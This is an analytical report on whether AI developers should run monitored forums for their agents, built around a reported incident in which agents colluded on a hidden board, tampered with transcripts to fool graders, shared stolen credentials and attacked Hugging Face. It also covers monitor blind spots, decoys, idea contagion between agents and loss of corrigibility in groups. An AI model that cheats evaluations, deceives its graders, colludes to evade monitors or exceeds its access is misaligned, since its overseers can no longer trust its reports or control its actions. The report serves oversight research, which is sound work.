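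Reading the messages therefore takes little work, but understanding them can take much more. The July messages were compressed and full of private references, so the researchers had to trace them back to the agents that wrote them to learn what they meant. But a monitor only has to notice that something is wrong, which it can do without a full history. An open discussion of how to fool a grader would have been enough of a sign.

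eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) puts the price of OpenAI's monitoring at about 20% more computing power during development. OpenAI keeps the cost down by reviewing in stages. Simple classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token, and only suspicious cases go to slower, more expensive AI investigators. A venue would add little to this bill, since messages make up a small part of what agents write. But it would not replace the monitoring either, because agents can still do harm without posting anything.

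The reviewers are another weak point. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as their analyst, although it had also taken part in the attack. They noticed no case in which it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have caught it. They also worried that reading about agents helping one another could make it more likely to do the same.

### Would agents with something to hide use it?

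An agent planning something forbidden has a reason to avoid a place that people monitor. The July agents' behaviour gives mixed evidence on how many agents would do so. They discussed stolen credentials in plain text, and in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, their stated reason for tampering with transcripts was always to deceive the automated grader, not people. Such agents might have used a monitored forum openly. But they worked hard to hide cheating from a grader they believed would read their transcripts. If they had thought the grader could also read the forum, they would probably not have posted their research on cheating there.

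Agents also preferred places where other agents already were. In July, they passed some files through outside services and other parts of the package store, but OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the store went through the main board. A busy official venue might attract agents for the same reason. But agents could discuss anything on the main board, which a monitored venue would not allow.

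Even if the worst exchanges stay elsewhere, a venue could make them easier to find by drawing harmless ones away. Suppose agents have 1,000 exchanges in unsanctioned channels, of which 100 are harmful. An investigator who picks one at random has a 10% chance of finding a harmful one. If a venue then attracts 90% of the harmless exchanges and 60% of the harmful ones, 90 harmless and 40 harmful exchanges remain outside it, and the investigator's chance rises to 31%. Staff would also find it harder to dismiss a secret board as agents helping one another, since agents would have a permitted place to do that.

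By the same figures, 40 harmful exchanges still take place outside the venue, which limits the benefit. These may well be the most serious ones, because the agents involved in them have the strongest reason to stay away.

Agents that know people are reading may also start to write in ways that reviewers can't follow. An operator could remove any post that its reviewers don't understand, but this might also remove many harmless posts. The July messages were hard to follow even though the agents didn't appear to be trying to hide them from people.

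### Decoy sites

Operators can look for agents outside the venue by setting up honeypots, which are decoys that look useful to an intruder but exist only to record who tries to use them. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, a post written when Claude 3.7 was new, proposes services that would be valuable to an AI agent acting on its own and nearly useless to anyone else, such as computing power sold without identity checks. Simple decoys would catch less capable agents, and more elaborate ones would warn of more capable agents. OpenAI is adding decoy tripwires to its own research systems.

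Decoys could undermine a declared venue if agents can't tell the two apart. The honeypots post treats doubt as a benefit, because agents that suspect a trap will waste effort trying to avoid it. But an agent deciding whether to report misconduct should have no doubt that the reporting page is real, because it may say nothing if it suspects a test or a trap. Suspicion doesn't always silence an agent, though. In DeepMind's first experiment, prover-phi complained even though it suspected a test.

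Commenters on the post disagreed about how much to disclose. One argued that nobody should discuss decoys in public, since future models may learn about them from training data. The post's author replied that early rogue agents would become overcautious if they knew decoys existed, which would itself be useful. Another commenter suggested admitting to having a decoy without saying what or where it is.

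That last suggestion could work alongside a venue. The operator could announce that it uses decoys, promise that the declared venue isn't one, and never build a decoy that imitates the venue. It would have to keep its word, because later models could learn about a broken promise from their training data. Nobody has tested whether agents would believe such a promise.

### When would a venue come out ahead?

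The choice depends partly on how many harmful exchanges would move to a monitored venue and what share of them reviewers would catch. In an invented example, agents have 100 harmful exchanges in unsanctioned channels and their operator catches 10% of them, so 90 escape notice. The operator then opens a monitored venue, and 60 of the exchanges move there. Reviewers catch 80% of those and miss 12. The operator still catches 10% of the 40 that stay elsewhere and misses 36, so 48 escape notice in total instead of 90.

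The venue might also lead to more harmful exchanges, for example by introducing agents that would not otherwise have met. If 48% of harmful exchanges go unnoticed, the number unnoticed is back to 90 when the total reaches 90 / 0.48 = 187.5. The venue therefore reduces the number of unnoticed harmful exchanges as long as it doesn't raise the total from 100 to more than 187.

This margin shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions.

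| Assumption | Escape notice, out of 100 | Venue helps up to |
|---|---|---|
| 60% move to the venue, and reviewers catch 80% of them | 48 | 187 exchanges |
| Only 20% move | 76 | 118 exchanges |
| Reviewers catch only 30% of those that move | 78 | 115 exchanges |
| Only 20% move, and reviewers catch only 30% of them | 86 | 104 exchanges |

In the last case, a 5% rise in harmful exchanges would wipe out the benefit.

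Counting all exchanges equally also overstates the venue's benefit if the most harmful ones stay outside. If each of the 40 exchanges that stay outside does three times as much harm as each of the 60 that move, the venue reduces unnoticed harm by 26%, compared with 47% when all exchanges are equally harmful.

The example so far compares a venue with weak monitoring alone, where the operator doesn't try to block channels. If the operator instead opened no venue but isolated its agents well enough to prevent 47 of the 100 exchanges, about 48 of the remaining 53 would escape notice, the same number as with the venue. If isolation prevented more than 47, fewer would escape than with the venue. If the operator did both, and isolation prevented 47% of the exchanges outside the venue, about 31 would escape, assuming that agents blocked outside the venue give up.

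Whether a permitted, monitored venue is safer depends mainly on four things nobody has measured: how many harmful exchanges would move there, what share of them reviewers would catch, what share operators catch elsewhere, and how many new harmful exchanges the venue would cause. OpenAI has searched its past training runs for unauthorised communication, but that kind of search can't count messages it doesn't detect. The number of new exchanges could matter most, because a venue can spread a harmful idea as well as expose it, as the shared library did in DeepMind's first run.

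## Could a shared venue make agents more dangerous?

A shared venue can make agents more dangerous because it exposes them to harmful messages they would not have looked for. In experiments, bad ideas pass from one agent to another, but most spread poorly, and a short warning stops nearly all of them. The more worrying risks are that many similar agents might accept the same message at once, or that agents that behave well alone might behave badly in a group.

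Hammond and colleagues raised this worry early, in 2025. According to Anderson, they warned that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". The July attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that groups can develop such capabilities, since agents combined discoveries that few of them could have made alone. The evidence that groups can develop such goals is much weaker.

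### Ideas that agents pass on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to create a mind virus, which they define as an idea or goal that leads any agent that adopts it to pass it on. They had a language model write candidate messages, kept those that spread best, and had the model revise them over several generations.

In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one had instructions to spread an idea by private message. Benign ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and two Chinese models, but agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. The agents that adopted it often edited files to preserve the idea, but they probed the surrounding cloud system in only 1 of 20 trials.

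A second experiment tested whether an idea could spread further. Each agent that carried the idea met new agents one at a time, and the researchers wiped the agents' context between meetings, so the idea survived only if an agent had saved it in a file. Agents passed the idea on in 55% of meetings if it was in the file that held their basic instructions, and in 17% if it was in another file. Since 88% of carriers had it in their instructions file, about half of all meetings produced a new carrier. At that rate, an idea keeps spreading if each carrier meets more than two new agents.

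On a forum, a carrier can reach hundreds of agents with one post, but each reader may be harder to persuade. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small copy of Moltbook, the same method failed to produce an idea that kept spreading. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea. The researchers also found several attempts on the real Moltbook, but none was very successful.

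That is reassuring about ideas that spread only if readers repost them. But a post that every agent reads doesn't need reposting, and Papadopoulos and colleagues think flooding a forum with automated posts might work better than a mind virus.

Most encouragingly, they found that agents became almost immune when their basic instructions included a paragraph warning of self-spreading ideas. This defence worked even against messages that the researchers had evolved to overcome it. Warned agents also often persuaded carriers to delete the idea.

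It is less clear that such a warning would have helped in July or in DeepMind's first experiment, where agents spread a way of cheating that they thought would work. An agent that is stuck has its own reason to copy a useful trick, whether or not the message urges it to tell others. The experiments are therefore better evidence about propaganda than about shared exploits.

More general reminders may not help either. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), groups of three agents played repeated games in which each could gain by exploiting the others, and drifted towards antisocial behaviour. Repeating the agents' standing instructions often made the drift worse, while reinforcing the model's existing traits reduced it. To protect agents on a forum, an operator would probably do better to warn them about a specific danger than to repeat their general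 rules.

Warnings also work best early. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a belief is harder to dislodge once it has taken hold in a population of agents than it is to prevent. If reviewers delete a false post a day late, agents may still believe it and repeat it to newcomers.

### Associations that a filter would miss

Reviewers can't remove a harmful message if nothing in it looks harmful. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. They told the model to favour each of the 1,000 three-digit numbers in turn and checked whether its favourite animal changed. Telling it to favour 613, for example, made it more likely to name the lion.

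The researchers then gave one agent such a number and told it to share its enthusiasm. It talked to a second agent, which talked to a third, and so on along a chain of six. Across ten numbers linked to lions, the last agent named the lion on average 3.1 times as often as the model normally did, although no message mentioned lions. Random numbers also had an effect, so some of this increase came from the conversation itself. The last agent named the lion about twice as often with the linked numbers as with random ones. For seven of the ten animals they tested, the researchers found no significant difference by the sixth agent.

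The effect on honesty was even smaller. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that made the model less truthful with numbers that made it more truthful. The third agent's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by 0.4 percentage points between the two, or about three of the 684 questions. The conversation itself lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% to about 74% with either kind of number.

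Anderson considers hidden associations much harder to filter than ordinary messages. That is true of the link between 613 and lions, but a reviewer could still notice agents praising a number for no reason. The associations are also specific to each model, so they should spread poorly among agents from different companies, though they could spread more easily among copies of a single model.

### When similar agents fail together

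Suppose 1,000 agents read a harmful post, and each has a 1% chance of acting on it. If they decide independently, about ten will act on each such post. If they are so alike that they always decide the same way, all 1,000 will act on about one post in 100, and none will act on the rest. The average is ten per post in both cases, but an operator prepared for ten may be unable to stop 1,000.

Anderson calls this a "sudden turn". He argues that developers look too hard for models that secretly pursue one bad goal everywhere, and not hard enough for models that go wrong only in certain situations. If a situation affects many copies at once, they can do great harm without planning anything. He considers this less dangerous than deliberate coordination by models waiting for a signal, but thinks developers underestimate it.

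Real agents fall between the two extremes. Some agents that read the July board refused to join in, and in DeepMind's first experiment, some copies of one model cheated while others objected. Nobody knows how similarly agents in general would react to the same post.

Similarity between the monitor and the agents also matters. Suppose one harmful post in 100 would persuade the agents, and the monitor misses 10% of harmful posts. If it misses them at random, one harmful post in 1,000 will both get past the monitor and persuade the agents. But if the monitor is another copy of the agents' model, it may miss the same posts that persuade them, and the figure could be as high as one in 100. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family. He says developers usually choose a different model, but less often one from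 a different family.

Closing a venue would not remove the danger, because similar agents also share other places. Anderson's examples include a company's code repository and a very popular website, where a hidden trigger could affect every agent that works there. A forum differs mainly in that any agent can add to it.

### Safe agents in unsafe groups

A group of agents can do harm that no member would do alone, as when Anthropic's simulated sellers agreed on minimum prices. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove a similar result about corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being so when they have to take one another into account.

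Agrawal and colleagues use a simple example in an earlier version of the paper. Two countries each have an AI system that detects a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act immediately, wait for a human to approve, or switch itself off. The table gives one system's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| This system's choice | Other is off | Other waits | Other acts |
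|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Wait for approval | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, a system gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so each system is corrigible alone. Waiting is still better if the other system waits. But if the other acts, its country secures its own cables first, and a system that waits gets only 2, so acting is better. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both systems to wait, and also for both to act, although both do better when both wait.

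The outcome depends on each system's estimate of the probability, q, that the other will act. Waiting has an expected value of 6 − 4q and acting has an expected value of 4 − q, so a system should wait as long as q is below two thirds.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that the agents can't communicate. If they could, a believable promise to wait would lower q, while a message that the other system had already acted would raise it to 1. A venue could carry either message. One July agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue, which shows how news of others' actions can matter, though the July agents were not rivals and had different payoffs.

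A promise to wait doesn't always help. In the final version of the paper, two agents at one company each control an advertising campaign. Both want the company to profit, but each expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose it. If the other campaign were off, each agent would ask the manager before launching. When both campaigns are possible, an agent that waits to ask risks letting the manager run only the other one, and the only equilibrium without random choices is for both agents to launch without asking. Even if the second agent waits, the first expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, so it would have a reason to break its promise.

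An important exception is when the payoffs from the agents' actions simply add up. Agents that are corrigible alone then remain corrigible together, because nothing one agent does changes what another gains by waiting. Operators could try to divide work this way, but agents often share a venue because their work interacts.

These proofs concern idealised agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single language model with a team of agents running on the same model, on 12 tasks. Ten tasks involved writing a business plan for a situation in which, according to regulators, real companies had broken US rules. The other two involved writing software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

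Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than the single model on business goals and worse on ethics. The single model refused more business requests, but about 78% of the ethics gap on the business plans remained when the researchers left refusals out. Human raters who didn't know who had written each plan gave the teams an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single model 0.72.

The gap was much smaller with a newer model on two of the three kinds of task.

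| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The researchers found no general ethical gap between teams and single agents with two GPT models, so teams are not always less ethical than their members. But a team may still behave badly even if its members behave well alone.

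Shen and colleagues trace the problem partly to how the teams divided their work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, lost sight of what the whole plan would do. When other agents raised ethical concerns, their teammates ignored them and then stopped emailing them. An objector would be harder to cut off on a forum, but other agents could still ignore it. DeepMind's whistleblowers failed to stop the cheating even though everyone could read their posts.

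Dividing up a task can also hide its purpose from a monitor. Anderson describes a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which human hackers split their attack into harmless-looking jobs for separate Claude agents. A monitor that checks one agent at a time can easily miss such a plan. A shared venue could make a group safer in this case, because reviewers would be more likely to recognise the plan if the agents discussed its parts in one place.

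### Do swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for three reasons. The first is how swarms form. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, access and help, so it is more likely to fail alone and to recruit others.

The second is drift, which Anderson considers more speculative. If agents in a swarm occasionally pick up new goals, those with the most ambitious goals have the most reason to win others over, so their goals should spread furthest. The third is selection. When operators shut down some swarms, the most persistent and best hidden will tend to survive, and he expects these to be more ambitious too.

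Anderson admits that the evidence from July is mixed. Agents did seek out others when they got stuck, as his account of formation predicts. But many were stuck because their tasks were impossible, and their goal of passing a test was not ambitious. He expects this to change as models improve, since capable agents will get stuck mainly on very ambitious goals. His prediction holds only if developers also stop giving agents impossible tasks.

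The July agents' methods became more ambitious, but Anderson himself notes that the swarm stayed focused on its evaluations. Breaking into another company to pass a test is extreme and dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the agents' goals became more ambitious.

The word "swarm" might encourage such drift. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that developers should pay attention when models call themselves a swarm, because people associate the word with destructive behaviour as well as with collective intelligence. The July agents called themselves a swarm, but working together may have led them to use the word, rather than the other way around.

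In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on a model's parameters and training, not on whole systems that struggle to survive. This general point weakens the argument from selection, because a swarm that avoids deletion doesn't have offspring that inherit its goals.

Selection can still favour hidden boards without any inheritance. Suppose agents have 90 boards in obvious places and 10 in obscure ones, and operators delete 90% of the obvious boards but only 20% of the obscure ones. Nine obvious and eight obscure boards remain, so the obscure share rises from 10% to 47%. But a board can be obscure because its users were lucky. Anderson's argument is weakest where it moves from persistence to ambition, because an agent can be persistent about a small task.

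### Could later models learn to seek out a venue?

Later models could inherit a swarm's behaviour if records of the swarm reach their training data. Anderson expects accounts of the July incident to appear in that data. A model trained on many stories about agents finding one another may learn that this is how agents behave. If its own behaviour then produces more such stories, the tendency could grow with each generation of models. He doesn't expect a large effect from one incident.

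Papadopoulos and colleagues also mentioned this possibility but did not test it. In one of their experiments, an agent wrote that it and its peers were "seeding the next generation of models" with the idea that AI systems can suffer. The remark shows that an agent can think of influencing its successors, but not that it would succeed.

Developers can remove such texts from training data, but traces may remain. Weckbecker and colleagues describe earlier research on subliminal learning, which found that a model can acquire another model's bias by training on its output, even when that output looks meaningless. Anderson fears that something similar could get past a filter if the training data came from a model that had been exposed to a swarm. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) adds that developers may be unable to trace the resulting fault to any one model.

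A private venue has an advantage over an improvised one because its operator knows where the records are and can keep them out of training. Messages on a public wiki or a public forum for agents, even a monitored one, can end up in any company's training data. Posts on such a forum might do some good by teaching later models to use a permitted forum when they need help. They might also lead models that had never looked for other agents to start looking.

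### Does a monitored venue add risk or move it?

A monitored venue mostly moves existing risk to where people can see it if the agents would have met anyway, but it adds a new risk if they would otherwise have stayed alone.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, and 60 of them find a hidden board because they are already looking for a way to cheat. A harmful post there persuades half of them, or 30. If the operator instead opens a forum that all 1,000 read, the same post persuades those 30 and perhaps 5% of the other 940, or 77 in total. But if reviewers delete the post after a fifth of the agents have read it, it will have persuaded only about 15, half as many as on the hidden board. The forum is safer as long as reviewers act before about 39% of the agents have read the post.

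Speed matters more on an official forum because it has more readers. A forum that agents visit only when they are stuck would add less risk than one that every agent reads on a timer.

An official forum would also have more honest readers. Agents that disapproved of the July board tended to leave, whereas agents with ordinary reasons to use a forum may stay and object. There is some evidence that this helps. The warned agents cured others, and Shen and colleagues found that teams scored higher on ethics when fewer members were told to ignore it, although the same teams did worse on business goals.

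Wariness has a similar drawback. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulates teams in which an attacker has taken control of one agent, and describes a trade-off between security and collaboration. Anthropic observes that agents work well with others they can treat as tools, but still have trouble dealing with long-lived peers that have their own goals. Correcting a peer's conduct requires this second kind of interaction.

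Honest agents that run on the same model as the other agents may fall for the same posts. They would probably protect a forum better if some of them ran on different models, and if they could impose sanctions, as in DeepMind's second experiment, instead of only objecting.

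## What would a monitored venue need, and which parts exist?

Engineers have built or designed most parts of a monitored venue, but as separate pieces and mainly for agents that do business with one another. An agent can already look up a service, sign a message and leave a record of its work. It is much harder to tie an agent to the company responsible for it, to get a person to act within minutes, and to penalise an agent that will soon stop running.

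### Discovery

Discovery is easy inside one company because the operator can put the venue's address in its agents' instructions, so they don't have to guess where others will look. On the open web, agents belong to many operators and need some way to find a venue they haven't been told about.

The main standard for contact between different companies' agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the current version. For example, an AI travel agent could use A2A to request a driving route from a mapping company's agent.

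1. The mapping company puts an agent card on its website, in a file with a fixed name and location. The card lists the agent's name, provider and skills, the addresses where it accepts requests, and the kind of login it requires.
2. The travel agent downloads the card and picks the first address whose connection type it supports.
3. It sends a message that describes the route it needs.
4. The mapping agent either replies at once or opens a task with its own number. It can pause the task to ask for more information or for approval.
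5. The travel agent checks on the task, or receives updates, until the route arrives.

Neither agent sees the other's model, memory, tools or plans.

The procedure works only if the travel agent knows which website to visit. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes two alternatives. A developer can give the agent a card directly, or the agent can search a registry, a catalogue of cards. But A2A sets no standard for registries, and few agents are listed in them. The Social Science Research Council's *Agents Need a Public Square* (2026) found only 100 public agents in what appeared to be the largest A2A registry. By comparison, one catalogue listed about 3,000 servers for MCP, a standard that connects agents to tools.

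A newer specification, Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), is meant to fill this gap. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* describes how organisations publish catalogues of their agents and tools under their own domain names, and registries index them. An agent can then describe its task in ordinary language and receive a list of matching services, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*. An agent that is missing a file could find a help forum this way if the forum's operator had listed it.

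*Agents Need a Public Square* argues that better directories won't be enough, because A2A still works like email. An agent that wants the cheapest flight has to know about every airline's agent and contact each in turn. If it could broadcast its request, the airlines' agents could respond.

The argument is strongest when an agent doesn't know who can help. Suppose 1,000 agents are running, and five of them have a file that another needs. If that agent asks the others one at a time in random order, it will have to ask about 167 of them on average to find the file, but on a forum it needs to ask only once.

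However, broadcasting moves much of the work to the readers. If all 1,000 agents post one such question and read everyone else's, they will read almost a million posts in total, whereas asking directly would take about 167,000 requests. Anthropic observes that passing context to an agent costs about as much as having the agent act on it. A large venue would therefore need search or topic pages so agents could skip most posts.

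A public forum also gives attackers a place to post instructions that hijack the agents that read them, according to the Social Science Research Council piece. But when two agents talk directly over A2A on their own servers, no third party logs the exchange, which is a serious drawback for oversight. A2A can help an agent reach a monitored venue, but private A2A conversations can't replace one.

### Identity

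Readers of a post need to know which agent wrote it and who answers for that agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues propose three tools for this in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). Identity binding links an agent to a person or company. A certificate backs a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID uniquely identifies one instance of an agent and can include its certificates and identity binding.

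A company could do most of this for its own agents with existing technology. It starts every instance, so it can issue each one a key, record its task and cancel the key when the instance stops. A key from the company would show the author's task and permissions, unlike the keys that agents published on the July board.

The existing tools for identifying agents across companies are patchy. Chan and colleagues note that a login token identifies an agent to one service but can't connect its activity on different services, or connect a subagent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses change, and several users can share one. A signed agent card is better, but Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that while the signature shows whether anyone has altered the card, the reader still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

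The Hugging Face attack shows why the link to an operator matters. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face had no standard way to use the attack traffic to identify OpenAI as the company responsible and ask it to intervene. The paper calls for a protocol in which a victim sends evidence of an interaction to the agent's vendor, and the vendor quickly traces it to the run that produced it. Under this protocol, agents wouldn't have to reveal their owners all the time.

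Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can discourage whistleblowing. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and release it only when necessary. An agent in a venue could then report misconduct under a pseudonym while its operator remained accountable.

The US government's work on standards is at an early stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The initiative promotes industry-led technical standards and open protocols. The law firm Pillsbury says that the initiative isn't binding, and that a related project on identity may lead to a demonstration of how existing access controls can apply to agents. In October, NIST staff published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*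 (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agents' identity and permissions.

Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government doesn't yet have a common system for its own agents either, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covers the whole process of delegation, and that no country has settled who is liable for an autonomous agent. A venue that accepts other companies' agents would therefore need its own contracts with their operators.

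### Rules

The venue also needs different rules for different tasks, because an exchange that helps a joint project would invalidate a test. One possible set of rules is below.

| Agent's task | What it can read | Where it can post |
|---|---|---|
| Joint project | Everything about the project | The project's pages |
| Ordinary work for a user | Public pages | Public pages, without the user's private data |
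| Test or training task for one agent | Nothing about its task | A page that only staff can read |

Software should enforce these limits, since instructions alone may not be enough. Some of the tools for this exist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes work by South and colleagues that extends common login standards to agents. Their method turns permissions written in ordinary language into access settings that an auditor can check.

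The operator also has to close the other routes between agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that developers limit communication between agents to intended channels and make infrastructure single-use where possible. If OpenAI had given each agent its own disposable package store, an agent could not have left a note there for another.

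A forum can leak information even when it refuses access. If an agent requests a page about its test and learns that the page is off limits, it can infer that other agents have the same test. A2A deals with a similar problem. Ghumare advises developers to give the same reply whether a task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it.

Agents taking a test could still write notes for later use if the venue sealed the notes until the operator retired the task. Until then, later agents might receive the same questions, as they did on the German wiki. If staff gave one agent a missing file, they would have to give it to every agent with that task or discard the comparison between their scores.

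An agent should never treat another agent's post as permission to do something risky, as one did in July when it acted on a peer's "GO". Under A2A's rules, pausing a task to request approval does not authorise anything, and credentials should arrive through a separate channel. A venue could likewise require a signed approval from the operator, which no other agent could issue.

Rules about messages won't prevent silent collusion, like the price matching in Anthropic's simulated market. If competing companies' agents use a venue, its operator should also watch outcomes such as prices.

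### Oversight

Chan and colleagues describe an oversight layer as a system that detects when an agent needs outside intervention and lets somebody intervene. Unlike agent IDs, it is useful even if only one company adopts it. Intervening can also mean helping, for example by giving a stuck agent information it lacks.

A good record would include every post, edit and deletion, the agent instance responsible for each, and every agent that opened the page where it appeared. Existing systems record much of this, but in different places. A2A gives each task and conversation an ID, but Ghumare notes that when one agent passes work to another that uses outside tools, each layer keeps separate records. A complete record is easier to keep on a single forum because the operator controls the whole log.

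Monitors from other model families also exist, and they are less likely to share the agents' blind spots. But a developer may not want to send confidential research to a competitor's model. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, though that model might be less capable than the agents it monitors.

The scarcest part is people with enough time to judge each alert. If a monitor had flagged 1% of the messages on the July board, staff would have received about 126 alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would have taken more than 31 hours a day, which is about four people's work.

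A second monitor could help staff set priorities. If either monitor flags a post, the software could hold the post until someone has read it. If both flag it, the software could also pause the agent that wrote it. Many harmless posts would be delayed a little, but a flagged cheat could not spread before staff reviewed it, even if it was the kind that spreads as fast as the one in DeepMind's first experiment.

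The software should also fail safely. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a sandbox that freezes an agent if its supervisor disconnects. Similarly, a forum could stop accepting posts whenever its monitors or reviewers go offline.

### Enforcement

According to Clark, Google DeepMind's researchers concluded from their first swarm that agents need "graduated sanctioning and conflict-resolution". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had found that communities which manage shared resources well often use graduated sanctions, punishing a first offence lightly and repeated offences more severely. For a venue, the steps might look like this.

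| Problem | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An agent disputes a result | Label the result as disputed and ask its author for evidence | Any agent can start this |
| The result is false | Remove it and notify every agent that opened it | An independent reviewer |
| The author does it again | Let it read but not post | An independent reviewer |
| An agent attacks a system or evades its limits | Stop the agent and cancel its score | The operator's staff, after an automatic pause |
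| An operator ignores its agents' breaches | Suspend all its agents | Whoever governs the venue |

Powers to review and expel worked in DeepMind's second experiment, but a business plan would be harder to review than a formal proof. Notifying readers when a result is found to be false is important because they may have copied it into their notes, and deleting the original would not remove those copies.

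Sanctions work only if an agent has something to lose. A person who cheats on a forum may lose a reputation built over years, but an agent may stop running within a minute, and its operator can start a fresh copy. Cancelling the agent's score may be the only effective penalty.

Even that may not deter an agent that is stuck. Suppose cheating gives it a 90% chance of an accepted answer, and the operator detects the cheat with probability d and cancels the score when it does. Cheating then succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − d). An agent that cares only about its score will cheat if this is higher than its chance of succeeding honestly.

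| Agent's best honest option | Chance of credit | Detection rate needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Work on a fairly easy task | 60% | 33% |
| Work on a very hard task | 10% | 89% |
| Report a broken task, which earns credit half the time | 50% | 44% |

An operator can therefore deter a stuck agent from cheating either by catching nearly all cheating or by rewarding honest reports that a task is broken. Rewarding reports is probably easier, but someone has to check that the task really is broken. Otherwise agents could earn credit by giving up on hard tasks.

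Settling disputes by vote also gives operators a reason to register many agents. If each agent has one vote, an operator with 50 agents can outvote 49 operators with one agent each. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could protect against such attacks. A venue that knew each agent's operator could count one vote per operator or draw at most one juror from each.

### Who should run it?

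The company that runs the agents is the obvious choice to operate the venue during training and testing. It can read the agents' chains of thought, stop them, and repair a broken task, and it doesn't have to persuade competitors to adopt the same system. But a company that discovers embarrassing behaviour has a reason to keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the wiki, so an outside auditor should have access to the full record.

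An auditor's approval can mislead too. Chan and colleagues cite the privacy certifier TRUSTe, which often approved websites without making the checks it claimed to. One study found that websites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a certificate, and certificates were easy to get.

On the open web, a venue run by one company would give that company a lot of power. Microsoft writes that "whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which held a discussion with 25 industry and government leaders, worries that a few platforms could decide which agents others can find. It favours building discovery on the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, which no single company controls. That would help agents find a venue, but somebody would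 still have to moderate it.

Several companies could run linked forums instead. *Agents Need a Public Square* describes social networks that already work this way, with independent servers that exchange posts. On one of them, Nostr, an author blocked by one server can still publish through others. This protects agents from an unfair moderator but makes a harmful post hard to remove. The companies would have to agree on how quickly each must act on another's removal notice.

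The most practical arrangement is for each developer to run a closed venue for its own training and tests, and to share warnings with other developers. A neutral body could run a separate public forum for agents that work on the web. Developers could start on closed venues immediately, but a public forum would need identity standards that are still missing.

### Who has to know about incidents?

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. They define a control incident as agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one. Both definitions can cover agents that have not yet harmed an outsider.

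By that standard, the message board that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June was at least a near-miss. Reporting it then could have warned others two weeks before the first breach at Hugging Face. But the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies have postponed defining a common severity scale.

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If both deadlines had applied to the discovery of 27 June, the New York report would have been due on 30 June and the California report on 12 July, a day after the first breach.

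However, California's law probably would not have covered that discovery. It counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that swap answers on a wiki would rarely meet either condition.

OpenAI's policy could cover these smaller cases. After the wiki incident became public, the company said it was "working on a framework for when and how we share AI misalignment incidents", according to Clark. To be useful, the framework should include near-misses, set deadlines and name the people OpenAI will contact. Those people should include the owner of an affected website, because whoever has to clean up may not know that the posts came from AI agents.

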